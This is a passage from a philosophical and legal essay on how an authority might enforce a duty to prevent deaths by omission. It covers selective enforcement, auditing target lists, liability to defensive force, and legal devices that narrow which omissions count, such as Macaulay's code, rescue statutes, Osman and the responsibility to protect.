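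Nathanson's first complaint also changes when almost everyone is guilty. An enforcer will rarely punish an innocent person, even if it picks names at random, but judging how guilty each person is will be much harder. One millionaire may have ignored a letter about a particular child, while another gave away half her fortune and then stopped. If the enforcer cannot tell them apart, it may severely punish the less guilty one.

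Van den Haag's argument also leaves out people whom the enforcer threatens but never punishes. Suppose a minister reminds the newspaper owner that he, like everybody else, is breaking the rule. The owner stops printing criticism of the government, and the minister takes no further action. No one has been punished, so a court has no prosecution to review, yet the minister has used a rule about saving children to silence a newspaper. Jackson's worry therefore applies even if everyone punished is guilty, and the more people the rule covers, the more of them an official can threaten.

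Van den Haag's reply to the unlucky target is a good one if the enforcer follows published priorities and imposes a penalty it would think fair for every violator. But if the enforcer chose him for some private reason, he is objecting to how it used its power, and proving his guilt doesn't answer that objection.

### Auditing a list of targets

An auditor can start by counting. Suppose an agency has chosen 40 targets, 12 of whom have publicly criticized the government. If one violator in ten is a critic, a random choice of 40 violators would include about four critics on average, and would include 12 or more only about once in 2,600 tries.

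The high number of critics among the targets does not prove bias, because critics may be richer than other violators and so able to prevent more deaths. If they make up a quarter of the violators with comparable records, the expected number is ten, and 12 is not unusual. The auditor therefore has to compare violators with similar records, as the speeding researchers did.

A real bias can also go undetected when the list is short. If each critic were 30 per cent more likely to be chosen than any other violator, the expected number of critics among 40 targets would rise only from four to about five, which nobody could distinguish from chance. Aggarwal and colleagues needed about 1,400 citations to find a difference of that size. With so few targets, the auditor will learn more from the enforcer's files than from the count.

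An audit could include these steps:

1. Ask for information on the violators whom the enforcer passed over, or on a random sample of them. The list of targets alone is not enough.
2. Find the published selection criterion and the reason for it, and check that the enforcer published both before it opened the first case. "We will pursue only landlords" is a criterion, but it isn't a reason.
3. Read how each file begins. If investigators started with a name and only later found a preventable death to go with it, they did what Jackson warned against.
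4. Remove the names and have someone else apply the criterion to the same violators. If that person chooses very different targets, the criterion is too loose to explain the enforcer's choices.
5. For each target, find the most similar violator whom the enforcer left alone. Compare the number of preventable deaths, the cost of preventing them, what each violator knew and the strength of the evidence, then ask the enforcer to explain the difference in treatment.
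6. Test the explanation on other cases. If the enforcer says that it spared large firms because they would have taken too long to investigate, check whether it also spared small firms with the same political connections.
7. Record how the enforcer learned about each target. If most of them had identified themselves, other violators will learn to keep quiet.
8. Count critics, political rivals and members of minorities among the targets, and compare their share with that among similar violators. Include people whom the enforcer warned, investigated or settled with, because a threat can be enough to silence someone.
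9. Ask what penalty the enforcer would impose if it could reach every violator. If the actual penalty is much higher, the targets are paying extra because other people escaped.

An enforcer that fails the second step is choosing arbitrarily unless the rule itself gives a reason for the choice. An unusual count at the eighth step is weaker evidence because it may have an innocent explanation, but the enforcer should have to give one. If the enforcer refuses to hand over the information in the first step, the auditor can't certify the list, even if each case looks reasonable by itself.

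## Deciding which violators may be forced

An enforcer can pass every step of an audit and still have no right to use force on the people it chose, because breaking a rule does not by itself make a person liable to force. A person is liable if using proportionate force on him to avert a harm would not wrong him. A driver who parks in front of a fire hydrant breaks a rule, but nobody may break his legs to get the car moved. A rule about preventable deaths can put at least 2.2 billion adults in breach, so an enforcer needs to know how many of them are liable and to how much force.

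### An attacker and a bystander

Oliver (2018), in *Liability and Culpability*, starts from a case of self-defence. Villain culpably attacks Victim, who will die unless she kills Villain first, and most people agree that she may. If two villains attack and she can survive only by killing both, she may still do so, although two people then die instead of one. Oliver therefore treats liability as a reason to give less weight to the liable person's interests. He warns that calling Villain "liable" only names the difference between Villain and an innocent passer-by, and we still have to explain it.

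Lippert-Rasmussen (2017) points out in *Pogge, poverty, and war* that a person is also liable only to a certain degree of force, from certain people and for a certain purpose. Victim's right to shoot Villain during the attack doesn't entitle a stranger to shoot him a year later. Defensive force has to prevent a harm, whereas the punishment van den Haag defended responds to a harm already done. An enforcer therefore can't use defensive force against a household over children who died last year, but might be allowed to use it to save children who would otherwise die next year.

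Some philosophers think the household is not liable to force because it attacks nobody. Helen Frowe, in *Defensive Killing* (2014), holds that bystanders cannot be liable because they contribute nothing to the threat. On her view, harming a bystander always infringes his rights, and only the need to avoid a much greater evil can justify it.

*Material contribution, responsibility, and liability* replies with a case in which a heavy cart is rolling downhill toward Vicky. Abel did not set it moving, but he knows that a button beside him would raise a fence in front of her, and he doesn't press it. The paper argues that Abel is now responsible for the threat continuing, though not for starting it. Vicky would not wrong him by bruising his finger to save herself, since he ought to have accepted that much harm to save her. If his refusal has increased the harm involved in saving her, he is liable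 to more than a bruise, because it is fairer for him to bear the extra harm than for her to.

The more culpable a bystander is, the more force he is liable to. A man who won't help Vicky because he prefers to finish his picnic is liable to less than one who hopes to see her die. According to the essay, Abel might be liable even to lethal force if he welcomed the deaths of twenty people whom he could save without any sacrifice. But this would probably be true of few real bystanders, because they rarely understand the situation so well and helping usually requires some sacrifice. The household is in the same position as these real bystanders, since it would have to find $4,500 rather than press a button and would never learn whose life it had saved.

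Two cases from the philosopher James Rachels, which Lippert-Rasmussen discusses, support the same conclusion. In the first, a man holds a child's head under water, and in the second, a man stands by while an unconscious child drowns. A third person may kill the first man if nothing else will save the child. She may impose only a much smaller harm on the second man, even if killing him would somehow save the child.

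Blake Hereth has a harder case, in which Rose sits in a canoe on an icy lake and refuses to help Jack out of the water because she has always wanted to watch someone drown. Jack can tip her out and take the canoe, though he knows she will die. Hereth thinks Rose is liable to this. Hedahl (2023) argues in *Crying Havoc and (Re)claiming Rights* that acting unjustly makes one person liable to another only if it violates a claim right, something the other could demand as their due. A doctor who treats the wrong patient first in an emergency acts unjustly, but no patient can demand to go before another.

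Jack is alone in the water, so he may well have such a claim on Rose. A household that can afford two rescues when ten people need rescuing is more like the doctor. It ought to save two of them, but none of the ten can claim that it owes a rescue to her in particular. If Hedahl is right, none of them could force the household to save her. An enforcer acting for all ten has a better case, because the ten together can claim two rescues from the household.

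### When the poor have a case for war

In *Just War and Human Rights* (1980), David Luban imagined two neighboring countries of similar military strength. One has plenty of rain and a food surplus, while mountains keep the rain from the other. When a drought threatens millions in the dry country with starvation, its neighbor keeps the surplus to itself. Luban thought the dry country would have a just cause for war. The war would be over an omission, because the neighbor did not cause the drought or block any other supply of food.

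Cécile Fabre took up the idea in *Cosmopolitan War* (2012), where she calls such conflicts subsistence wars. She argues that people have a right to the resources they need for a minimally decent life, so the affluent have a duty to help those who lack them and a separate duty not to subject distant strangers to severe deprivation. She thinks the affluent violate the second duty through trade barriers, patents, debt collection and support for dictators. She also argues that a grave violation of these rights can be a just cause for war even if nobody uses weapons or intends the harm. She concludes that affluent people who fail in these duties can be liable to force from the poor.

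A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews criticizes Fabre's *Cosmopolitan War* for taking contested assumptions about just war for granted. Statman's more serious objection, in *Fabre's Crusade for Justice* (2014), is that Fabre permits far more wars than traditional theories would. A just war also needs, among other things, a reasonable chance of success and no peaceful alternative. Statman argues that when these conditions are far from being met, calling a war justified "in principle" is misleading and possibly dangerous.

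His objection is strong if the poor would have to fight for themselves, because they would almost certainly lose. It is weaker if a coalition of powerful states would fight for them and have a good chance of winning. A different argument would be needed to limit such a coalition's use of force.

Gerhard Øverland argued in 2011 that if contributing to poverty gives the affluent a stringent duty to address it, then the victims may defend themselves with force, and third parties may use force on their behalf. His argument depends on Pogge's claim that the affluent actively harm the poor. An enforcer would want to rely on the permission for third parties.

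The main difficulty is that contributing remotely to a harm does little to show that someone acted wrongly. The philosopher Saladin Meckled-Garcia observes that a shop does no wrong by selling kitchen knives, even though the owner knows that a few buyers will hurt people with them. The comparison is a better defense of households that buy goods under unfair trade rules than of the officials who negotiated those rules.

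Even the officials may only be enabling harm, a category that Barry and Øverland, in later work, placed between doing and allowing harm. In one of their examples, a cart full of water is rolling toward someone who will die of thirst without it, and another person puts a rock in its way. A patent that keeps a cheap drug from patients seems much like the rock. Barry and Øverland suggested that people may have to sacrifice less to avoid enabling harm than to avoid doing it, so the officials may be liable to less force than Øverland's first argument implied.

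Lippert-Rasmussen's *Global Injustice and Redistributive Wars* (2013) also reasons from Pogge's claim, and his 2017 article defends the argument with two invented scenarios. In one, rich countries impose patent rules that stop poor countries from making a cheap Ebola medicine, and 18 million people die each year. In the other, factories in rich countries produce the Ebola virus as a by-product, and their governments dispose of it cheaply by dropping it on poor countries, killing the same number each year. In both, the rich countries' voters support the policy and nobody intends the deaths.

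He argues that the scenarios are morally equivalent, so if voters who share responsibility for the bombing are liable to defensive force, voters who share responsibility for the patents are too. This doesn't mean that anyone may kill them deliberately. Ordinary voters might be liable to less force than politicians, or only to harm that the poor cause as a side effect of defending themselves.

Räikkä (2014), in *Redistributive Wars and Just War Principles*, objects that people are liable only if they are culpable. On his view, citizens of rich countries are not culpable, because they have no obligation to spend their days studying what might cause global poverty. Lippert-Rasmussen replies that people can be liable without being culpable. He borrows an example from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, in which a careful driver's brakes fail and either she or a pedestrian must suffer. It's fairer for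 the driver to suffer, because she chose to take the car out.

This reply is much less useful against someone who merely fails to help. The driver put the pedestrian in danger, but the child would be in the same danger if the household had never existed. Because the household did not create the risk, the case for its liability rests on culpability, so what it knew matters a great deal.

Pogge (2013) rejects the warlike conclusion in his reply to Lippert-Rasmussen and commits himself, though not unconditionally, to pursuing justice by nonviolent means. He denies that anyone can forfeit the right to life, even by supporting genocide. He accepts that killing a supporter of genocide may sometimes be right, but only because the need to stop the killing outweighs that person's right. An enforcer that followed him would have to show that the need for each use of force outweighed the target's rights,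 and could not justify force by placing the target in a class of liable people.

A drafter who wants to use force against omissions gets little support from Øverland or Lippert-Rasmussen, because their arguments apply only if the rich cause the harm. Lippert-Rasmussen doesn't believe Pogge's claim that they do. He is also inclined to think it would be wrong to wage war on rich countries merely to make their citizens fulfil a duty to help. The drafter would have to rely on Luban and on the part of Fabre's argument about the duty to help.

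### Lazar's responsibility dilemma

McMahan's *Killing in War* (2009) says that people become liable to lethal force if they are morally responsible for an unjustified threat. Slight responsibility can be enough. A gunsmith who legally sells a gun to a man who then attacks his former boss is responsible to some degree, because she chose to sell it and knew that buyers sometimes misuse guns. But McMahan wanted to protect civilians, and argued that soldiers with a just cause may kill almost all enemy soldiers but hardly any enemy civilians.

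Lazar (2010), in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, argues that no consistent threshold of responsibility makes soldiers liable to attack while sparing civilians. A threshold low enough to cover a frightened conscript who never fires his rifle, or a cook on an aircraft carrier, also covers taxpayers, voters and even the teacher who taught a gunner mathematics. Few people in the hostile state except children would be safe from attack.

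A high threshold protects the taxpayers and the teacher, but it also protects the cook, the conscript and any soldier who had good reason to believe his government's lies. Soldiers on the just side cannot tell these people from the more responsible ones during a battle, and pilots and gunners aim at coordinates rather than individuals. The just side would therefore have to stop fighting.

Write *r* for a person's degree of responsibility and *h* for the threshold. McMahan needs a value of *h* for which

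*r*(soldier) ≥ *h* for every enemy soldier whom the just side must fight, and

*r*(civilian) < *h* for every civilian whom it must spare.

If even one of those soldiers is less responsible than one of those civilians, no such value exists. Lazar therefore needs to show only that the two groups overlap in responsibility, not that soldiers in general are as innocent as civilians. He also rejects the low threshold, because he thinks slight responsibility can't justify killing anyone.

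In the omissions version of the dilemma, preventable deaths replace the unjustified threat. The people whom the enforcer must constrain to prevent those deaths replace the enemy soldiers, and the violators whom it would be outrageous to attack replace the civilians. Responsibility depends on what each person knew, how easily they could have helped, and whether helping was their job.

The government that cut its vaccine budget shows how the groups can overlap. Suppose 55 of its 100 legislators voted for the cut, so the enforcer must change at least six votes to reverse it. Three of the 55 read a forecast of the deaths before voting, and score 7 out of 10 for responsibility. The other 52 followed their party without reading it, and score 3. An ordinary household that vaguely knows that mosquito nets save lives also scores 3. If the threshold is 4, the enforcer may constrain only the three who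 read the forecast, which is too few to reverse the cut. Lowering the threshold to 3 lets it constrain enough legislators, but also makes every such household liable.

The scores are invented, and a fuller account would probably give legislators more responsibility because of their office. The analogy with war is also weak. An enforcer can usually take months to collect evidence and hold hearings, so a high threshold is easier to apply than on a battlefield. An enforcer can also partly succeed, because each rescue it compels may save a life even if it compels no others, whereas an army allowed to fight only a few of its enemies will probably lose. A low threshold is less frightening when the enforcer takes $50 rather than a life. Finally, taxpayers help pay for a war, while a household that gives nothing to a clinic doesn't add to the danger.

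Omissions make the dilemma worse in one respect. Lazar's argument assumes a just side that is not responsible for the threat, but under a rule about preventable deaths, a low threshold makes most of the enforcer's own staff liable too.

### Trying the replies on equal violators

The replies to Lazar are easiest to compare when the violators are identical. Suppose 1,000 households receive the same letter asking for $4,500 to reopen a clinic. Each has $5,000 to spare, and each throws the letter away for the same selfish reason. A patient will die unless the clinic gets the money, and the enforcer must decide whom to force.

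McMahan's main reply is that liability comes in degrees. Lazar illustrates this with a thief who is about to take a vase. The owner could break a bottle over his head, which is sure to work. She could tackle him, which is just as sure but would bruise her, or kick his shins, which hurts him least but might fail. The more responsible the thief is, the more the owner may favour a method that is sure to work and spares her any injury. Similarly, an enforcer could be harsher with a minister who read the forecast than with a household.

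Ranking people by their causal contribution is difficult, and Frowe notes that recent work casts doubt on whether such contributions have sizes. Large numbers add another problem. McMahan thinks that if enough slightly responsible guards are holding an innocent prisoner, killing any of them may be disproportionate. Lazar objects that guards could then escape liability by recruiting more guards. Similarly, if the 1,000 households divided responsibility for the patient's death, each would be responsible for a thousandth of it and could reduce its share by persuading others to ignore the letter. All 1,000 households are equally responsible, however the enforcer measures responsibility.

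Proportionality limits how much force the enforcer may use. On one view that Lippert-Rasmussen considers, nobody may enforce a person's duty by imposing a greater burden on her than she was required to bear to fulfil it. The enforcer could then take $4,500 from a household but could not imprison the family. The reasoning about Abel would allow the enforcer to take somewhat more if the delay had raised the clinic's costs. Either way, the limit is the same for every household.

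A strict necessity requirement would again prevent the enforcer from acting, because forcing any particular household is unnecessary if forcing the one next door would work just as well. Lazar notices the same problem in war, where no single tactic is strictly necessary if there are several ways to win. He therefore considers a looser requirement, that an army choose the way to win that causes the least suffering to people who are not liable. That would let the enforcer act, but forcing any of the 1,000 households would satisfy it equally well.

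Taking property before using violence works better. Violence against a householder doesn't help the patient, whereas $4,500 from any one household reopens the clinic. The enforcer could also avoid choosing among the 1,000 households by taking $4.50 from each, but it would need to reach them all. If it can handle only one case, it still has to choose which household pays the full amount.

Some households may resist violently when the enforcer comes to collect. Lippert-Rasmussen holds that people can become liable by trying to stop the poor from ending an injustice, even if they were not responsible for the injustice. A household that attacks a collector would similarly give the enforcer a reason to use force against it and not its neighbors. This reason depends on the collector having a right to the money, and the enforcer must still decide which household to approach first.

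The enforcer could instead target the violator whose compliance would save the most lives. It would then constrain the minister before any of the households, since restoring the vaccine budget would save 300 children and reopening the clinic would save one patient. This is a sensible way to use limited capacity, but it is dangerous when the threshold is low.

Lazar imagines a country that can defend itself by fighting a conventional war, in which 20,000 innocent people on its own side would die. It could instead win by attacking the enemy's economic, political and social institutions, which would kill 72,000 adults and 18,000 children. McMahan leaves harm to liable people out of the calculation. On his view, if all the adults are liable, the country should attack the institutions, because only the children's deaths are weighed against the 20,000. A coalition that treated every adult in a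 sanctioned country as liable could ignore adult deaths from its sanctions in the same way. To avoid this, an enforcer would have to count harm to liable people too, even if it gave that harm less weight.

Counting lives also gives no reason to force one of the 1,000 households rather than another, because forcing any one of them would save the same patient. A lottery or alphabetical order would select a household, but not because of anything it had done.

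## Repairing the rule by narrowing which omissions count

A drafter can narrow the rule to count only some omissions, so that none of the 1,000 equally guilty households breaks it and the enforcer doesn't have to choose among them. The aim is to leave few enough violators for the enforcer to handle. Legislators, courts and diplomats have tried several ways of narrowing rules like this, and each way excuses some people who behaved very badly.

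### Omissions that are already illegal

The British historian and politician Thomas Babington Macaulay drafted a criminal code for British India in the 1830s. Many of its crimes consisted of causing some harm, so he had to decide when failing to prevent a harm should count as causing it. He chose to punish an omission exactly like an act, but only if the omission was already illegal for some other reason. Under his definition, which Freeman quotes in *Criminal Liability and the Duty to Aid the Distressed*, an omission is illegal if it is an offence, if it breaches a direction of law, or if the victim could sue over it in a civil court.

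In Macaulay's examples, a man who voluntarily causes someone's death by not feeding him commits murder if he is the victim's jailer or unlawful captor, if he is a nurse hired to feed the victim, a bedridden patient, or if the victim is his infant child. It is not murder if the victim is a beggar with no claim on him except "that of humanity". A man who fails to warn a traveler that a river is too swollen to ford commits murder if the authorities posted him there to give warnings, or if he had contracted to guide the traveler. A mere bystander commits no crime. Macaulay thought hardly anyone would call a surgeon a murderer for refusing to go from Calcutta to Meerut to operate, even if he were the only person in India who could save the patient.

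Section 32 of the Indian Penal Code of 1860 provides that, unless the context shows otherwise, "words which refer to acts done extend also to illegal omissions" (lawx.in, *Section 32 of The Indian Penal Code, 1860*). India adopted a new code in 2023, and devgan.in's *BNS Section 3* shows the same words in it.

That sentence limits which omissions count almost entirely through the word "illegal". Court Kutchehry's *Khadim Sheikh Vs The Queen* reports a case in which a man admitted to a magistrate that he had seen a theft and kept quiet. The trial judge told the jury to convict him of abetting the theft by an illegal omission. The appeal judges ordered his release because he was not one of the people the law required to report what they had seen.

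If the rule about preventable deaths had the same limit, the household would not break it by keeping its savings, because it had no legal duty to support the clinic. The firm could charge any price for its drug unless a contract or price law limited it. The government would break the rule only if a statute required it to run the vaccine program. The violators would be roughly limited to the people whom someone had already put in charge of preventing a death. For child deaths, a generous upper limit on their number was 25 million, compared with billions under the broad rule.

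Courts in the United States narrow liability in much the same way. Babcock, in *Cabining Criminal Omission Liability*, notes that a but-for test alone would make people liable for failing to donate to a soup kitchen, so courts require a duty as well as a causal link. The duty may come, for example, from a contract, from a family relationship, or from having taken charge of someone or put them in danger.

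Narrowing the rule this way excuses some ugly conduct. In 1907 a Michigan court considered the case of a married man who had failed to get help for his mistress after she took morphine and fell into a stupor. He would have had a legal duty to help his wife, but the court compared him and his mistress to two men who had gone drinking together, and held that he had no such duty to her.

A more basic complaint is that the device assumes what the drafter was supposed to decide. Freeman says that Macaulay merely tells us what we already know, that the law imposes no general duty to help strangers, and adds that the philosopher Joel Feinberg accused Macaulay of begging the question. Perhaps the beggar should be able to sue too. A rule based on existing duties also has all their gaps. A legislature breaks no duty if it repeals the statute that guarantees vaccines before cutting the vaccine budget,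 and in a country that never passed such a statute, it can cut the budget without repealing anything. Babcock suggests that even a sea captain's duty to rescue passengers may disappear if he announces before sailing that he will leave anyone who falls overboard to drown.

Babcock tries to give the list of duties a better justification by arguing that people are liable for an omission only when something they did earlier helped cause the harm. A nurse took the job, so nobody else was watching the patient. James and Jennifer Crumbley, the Michigan parents convicted in 2024 after their son shot people at his school, had given him the handgun that they then failed to secure. The argument works well in these cases because the earlier act left someone dependent or in danger. It is weaker for parents in general. Babcock says that parents cause everything that happens to their child because they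 conceived or adopted the child and raised it, but by that standard the grandparents are causes too.

One can also defend the narrow rule by denying that people have any wider moral duty. Davis (2024) holds that morality forbids certain actions but never requires anyone to help, unless they have agreed to. If he is right, a rule limited to duties people have accepted leaves out nothing they owe. But a drafter who included omissions because she agreed with Engels or Harris cannot use this defense, since it contradicts her reason.

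### Easy rescues

A second way to narrow the rule is to count failures to help strangers, but only in emergencies. The legal scholar James Barr Ames described the standard case in a 1908 lecture, retold in *Foundations of the Duty to Rescue*. A man falls into a river and cries out, and someone on the bridge above could save him by throwing him a rope lying nearby. Under the common law, the person on the bridge could walk on. Ames found it hard to see why the law should stay that way.

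Much of continental Europe has a different rule. In Germany, a person who fails to help in an accident or emergency can go to prison for up to a year if the help was necessary and could reasonably be expected of him. He need not put himself in serious danger or neglect another important duty. In France, a person can go to prison for up to five years for failing to help someone in peril when he could have helped, or called for help, without risk. Vermont is one of the few American states with a general duty to help. Its statute requires people to give reasonable assistance to anyone exposed to grave physical harm if they can do so without danger to themselves, and the penalty for breaking it is a fine of up to $100.

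These laws also create a separate and usually much less serious offence of failing to help. Macaulay's rule counted an illegal omission as the act itself, so the only choices were murder or no offence. In 2017 a court in Essen fined three bank customers between €2,400 and €3,600 for walking past an elderly man who had collapsed in the lobby. He died about a week later, and medical evidence suggested that quicker help would not have saved him. The customers would not have been guilty under a but-for test, but the German offence doesn't require proof that the victim would have lived.

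Freeman gives a good reason to punish letting someone die as a lesser offence than killing. He is responding to the legal philosopher Michael Moore, who argued that drowning a child is much worse than letting it drown, because only the killer makes the world worse. Freeman accepts that killing is worse, but this doesn't make letting a child drown less serious than stealing its pacifier, which the law punishes. So Moore's argument supports a lighter sentence for letting a child drown than for drowning one, but it doesn't show that letting a child drown should go unpunished.

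A rescue statute seems to have very few violators. The American legal scholar David Hyman, in *Rescue Without Law* (2006), looked for American cases in which someone could easily have rescued another person and did not. He found an average of fewer than two documented cases a year. Many more must go unrecorded, since these failures to rescue rarely have witnesses. Still, even if the true figure were a thousand times as high, American prosecutors could charge everyone they identified. People could again infer something about a person from the fact that he broke the rule, as they could in the town with twelve violators.

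The number stays small only if the duty is confined to emergencies, and Richard Epstein, a libertarian legal scholar, doubted that anyone could confine it on principle. In *A Theory of Strict Liability* (1973), he imagined a charity asking a man for $10 to save a starving child in a country at war. The man would not miss the money, and there are more hungry children than donors. Epstein asked why a law that can make the man throw a rope can't also make him pay the $10, and then another $10.

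Macaulay had the same worry. He admitted that a rich man who lets someone starve at his feet may be worse than many of the people his code would punish. But if a rich man commits murder by refusing a starving beggar a copper coin, Macaulay could not see how to excuse a poor man who refuses to share his rice, or a rich man who refuses to spend 1,000 rupees to save the beggar's life.

Feinberg replied in *Harm to Others* (1984) that the law can work without a sharp natural line between plainly easy rescues and plainly dangerous ones, even though many doubtful cases fall in between. A legislature can require only the plainly easy rescues and leave juries to decide what was reasonable, as they do in many other areas of law. Smith (2005), in *Feinberg and the Failure to Act*, reports Feinberg's conclusion that criminal law may properly punish a random bystander who fails to rescue a stranger in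 serious danger when the rescue would have been easy.

That answers Macaulay's question about the 1,000 rupees better than it answers Epstein's about the $10, because giving $10 is easier than throwing a rope. Freeman addresses the smaller sum by separating a duty to aid the distressed, who need immediate help from somebody nearby, from a duty to aid the destitute, whose need is permanent and widespread. He doesn't want criminal courts to enforce the duty to the destitute against individuals, because "everyone, no matter what means they took, would be in violation of it." He argues that poverty results mostly from how a society arranges property and work, so governments should deal with it through public assistance, and individuals should pay the necessary taxes.

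Freeman's test for a duty that courts can enforce comes from Immanuel Kant's idea of a perfect duty, which requires a definite action toward a definite person in definite circumstances. The duty to the man in the river meets all three conditions. The household's duty to the clinic meets none, since the household could give to many programs at any time and would never learn whom it had saved. *Feinberg on Rescue, Victims, and Rights* attributes to Feinberg a similar requirement that every punishable failure to rescue must have a victim.

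A charity could get around the test. Suppose it telephones one household and explains that a particular girl will die tonight unless somebody pays $50 for her treatment. The action, the person and the occasion are now definite. If the household pays, the charity can call tomorrow about her brother. The drafter could exclude the calls by requiring the rescuer to be physically present, but distance doesn't seem to make the girl's death matter less. The drafter can better defend the limit on practical grounds. Most people come across very few drowning strangers in a lifetime, so a duty to help each one will never exhaust them, whereas a charity could call every night.

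### What the state knew and what it could afford

States can't easily excuse an omission by saying they weren't there, because they have police, inspectors and health departments everywhere. The European Court of Human Rights therefore limited states' duty to protect life in a different way in *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998). A London schoolteacher had become obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman. The police learned about some of the teacher's strange behavior and about vandalism at the family's home in the months before he shot Ahmet and killed the boy's father. The family argued that the police should have acted sooner.

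Under the test that the Court adopted, the family had to show that

- the authorities knew, or ought to have known at the time, of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person from someone else's criminal acts, and
- they failed to take measures within their powers that, judged reasonably, might have been expected to avoid that risk.

The Court added that the duty should not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities, since policing a modern society is difficult and requires many choices about priorities and resources. It found by seventeen votes to three that the British police had not breached the duty. In the majority's view, the police did not know or have reason to know at any decisive stage that the Osmans' lives were in real and immediate danger.

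The second condition is easier to satisfy than the but-for test. The family had to prove only that the missing measures might reasonably have been expected to protect the father, not that he would have lived. The first condition and the limit on burdens narrow which omissions count. They also solve the problem of the household that can afford two rescues when ten people need one, because a police force that has sensibly used its officers on the gravest threats isn't in breach for failing to act on the others.

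The test is a poor fit for public health, because a minister who cuts a vaccine budget after reading a forecast does not know of any immediate risk to an identified child.

The Court has not always required identified victims. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul that buried a neighboring slum and killed 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities about the methane almost two years earlier. The Court held Turkey responsible, although nobody could have known in advance which residents would die. A drafter could likewise extend the rule to known dangers to a defined group, such as unvaccinated children in one district. That would bring the minister back within the rule, along with many other officials who have seen forecasts of harm, so the limit on burdens would have to exclude more cases.

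It is not clear that it could. "Disproportionate" has no numerical threshold, and a court has to compare the cost of a program with everything else the government might have done with the money. Judges are usually reluctant to do this, which helps explain why the *Osman* test leaves the authorities so much discretion.

### A closed list of harms

Drafters have more reason to be cautious when the enforcer is a coalition of states with armies. Under the responsibility to protect, each state must protect its own people from certain atrocities, and other states should step in through the United Nations if it manifestly fails. A commission convened by Canada set out the idea in 2001 in a broad form. It would have allowed military intervention against large-scale loss of life even if the cause was a government's neglect or inability to act, and it covered natural disasters in which the government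 would not or could not help.

At the World Summit in 2005, governments agreed to apply the principle only to genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They also left the Security Council to decide on any use of force case by case. Many governments, especially those of former colonies, feared that powerful states would use a looser duty as a pretext for invading them. Treaties and international courts had already defined most of the four harms, so a coalition could not simply announce that a failing clinic was one of them. Almost every government could also sign such a list.

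The list limits which kinds of harm count, but it still includes omissions. A government that stands by while a militia commits genocide has failed in its responsibility even if its own soldiers took no part. Macaulay took the reverse approach, covering every kind of harm in the code but only certain omissions.

The list's limits became clear within three years. Cyclone Nargis struck Myanmar in May 2008 and left about 138,000 people dead or missing. The ruling generals delayed visas for foreign aid workers and refused to let French, British and American ships off the coast deliver their supplies. Bernard Kouchner, the French foreign minister, proposed that the Security Council invoke the responsibility to protect and authorize aid deliveries without the generals' consent. China and others opposed him, as did the UN's humanitarian chief, John Holmes, who thought confrontation would not help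 the survivors.

Kouchner's opponents were right that the 2005 wording does not list cyclones. Gareth Evans, who had co-chaired the 2001 commission, suggested that the generals' obstruction might itself be a crime against humanity if it was bad enough. The treaty of the International Criminal Court gives this some support, because it counts deliberately depriving people of food and medicine as a means of extermination. But the treaty also requires a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and it would have been hard to prove that the generals were attacking anyone rather than protecting their power with complete indifference to the consequences.

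Three weeks after the storm, UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon flew to Myanmar and persuaded the generals to admit foreign aid workers, and Myanmar's Southeast Asian neighbors helped coordinate the relief. We can't tell whether a Security Council threat would have made the generals open the country sooner or close it altogether. Some people whom earlier help could have saved probably died during those three weeks, and the list gave other states no grounds to act.

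Ban defended the limit in his 2009 report, *Implementing the Responsibility to Protect*. He wrote that extending the principle to disasters, AIDS or climate change would undermine the 2005 agreement and "stretch the concept beyond recognition or operational utility." He wanted a narrow scope but a deep response, in which states and the UN would use every means of prevention and assistance against the four harms. His first reason is political, since governments that had accepted a short list might withdraw from a long one. His second resembles the problem with the broad rule about preventable deaths. If every deadly government failure activates the same duty, nearly every government is at fault and the Security Council can no longer use the label to decide where to act.

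### Fair shares

The devices so far excuse the household entirely. A drafter who thinks it owes something can instead limit how much. The philosopher Liam Murphy proposed such a limit in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000). He argued that helping people in need is a shared project, and that nobody has to sacrifice more for it than they would if everyone did their part, even when others don't.

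One can calculate a share by dividing the cost of all the rescues according to ability to pay:

*sᵢ* = *T* × *wᵢ* / Σ*wⱼ*,

where *sᵢ* is what person *i* owes, *T* is the total cost and *wᵢ* is a weight that is larger for richer people. At $45,000 a rescue, preventing 3.8 million child deaths a year would cost $171 billion, and an equal split among the 2.2 billion adults who own more than $10,000 came to less than $80 each. If each of the 60 million millionaires among them instead counts ten times as much as anyone else, an ordinary member of the group owes about $62 a year, and a millionaire owes about $624.

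These sums are rough. A more progressive scale would move much of the cost from the ordinary payer to the billionaire, and adding hospitals and sewers might make the total far larger. But the household can meet the resulting demand in full. Once it pays $62, it has a safe harbour until next year, however many children remain in danger.

If only one person in a hundred paid, they would raise $1.71 billion, enough for about 380,000 rescues at $4,500 each. Roughly 3.4 million children would still die, and those who had paid would be blameless for all of these deaths. Murphy accepts that his principle can leave people without help. He thinks it is unfair to make those who have done their part also do what others failed to do, though the children lose far more from that failure than the payers would by making up for it.

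The fair-share limit looks worst in nearby emergencies. Suppose two strangers reach a pond where two children are drowning. One stranger walks away, and the other pulls out a child. Her fair share was one rescue, so on a strict reading she may leave the second child to drown, although she could reach him in a minute. Most people would find this monstrous. The drafter could avoid this result by applying fair shares to lasting poverty and a rescue duty to emergencies, following Freeman's division between the destitute and the distressed.

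Fair shares alone do not reduce the number of violators. If ninety-nine people in a hundred don't pay, almost 2.2 billion are still in breach, and an agency that handles 60,000 cases a year can still pursue only a small fraction of them. But fair shares make full compliance possible and cheap, so an authority can collect the money instead of looking for violators. Employers can deduct $62 from wages along with other taxes, and then only evaders break the rule. Freeman thinks criminal law should punish people who don't pay taxes for public assistance, which enforces the duty to the destitute indirectly.

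His argument assumes a state that can tax everyone and spend the money on its own poor. Most of the children in the calculation live in countries whose governments cannot tax the people who would pay. An international agreement could set each country's contribution and let its government collect the money, but someone would then have to enforce the agreement against governments that didn't pay.

### The neglect that a narrow rule excuses

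Any of these limits will sometimes protect an actor who should have done far more. Sabasteanski (2023), in *Administrable Omissions Liability in Public Law*, collects examples from American law, under which people can rarely hold the government liable for failing to act. She begins with the Covid-19 pandemic. San Francisco shut down on March 16, 2020, with just under forty confirmed cases. New York waited six more days to announce a stay-at-home order, when it had more than 15,000. She cites an estimate that acting one week earlier would have saved between 16,607 and 19,682 lives in New York City.

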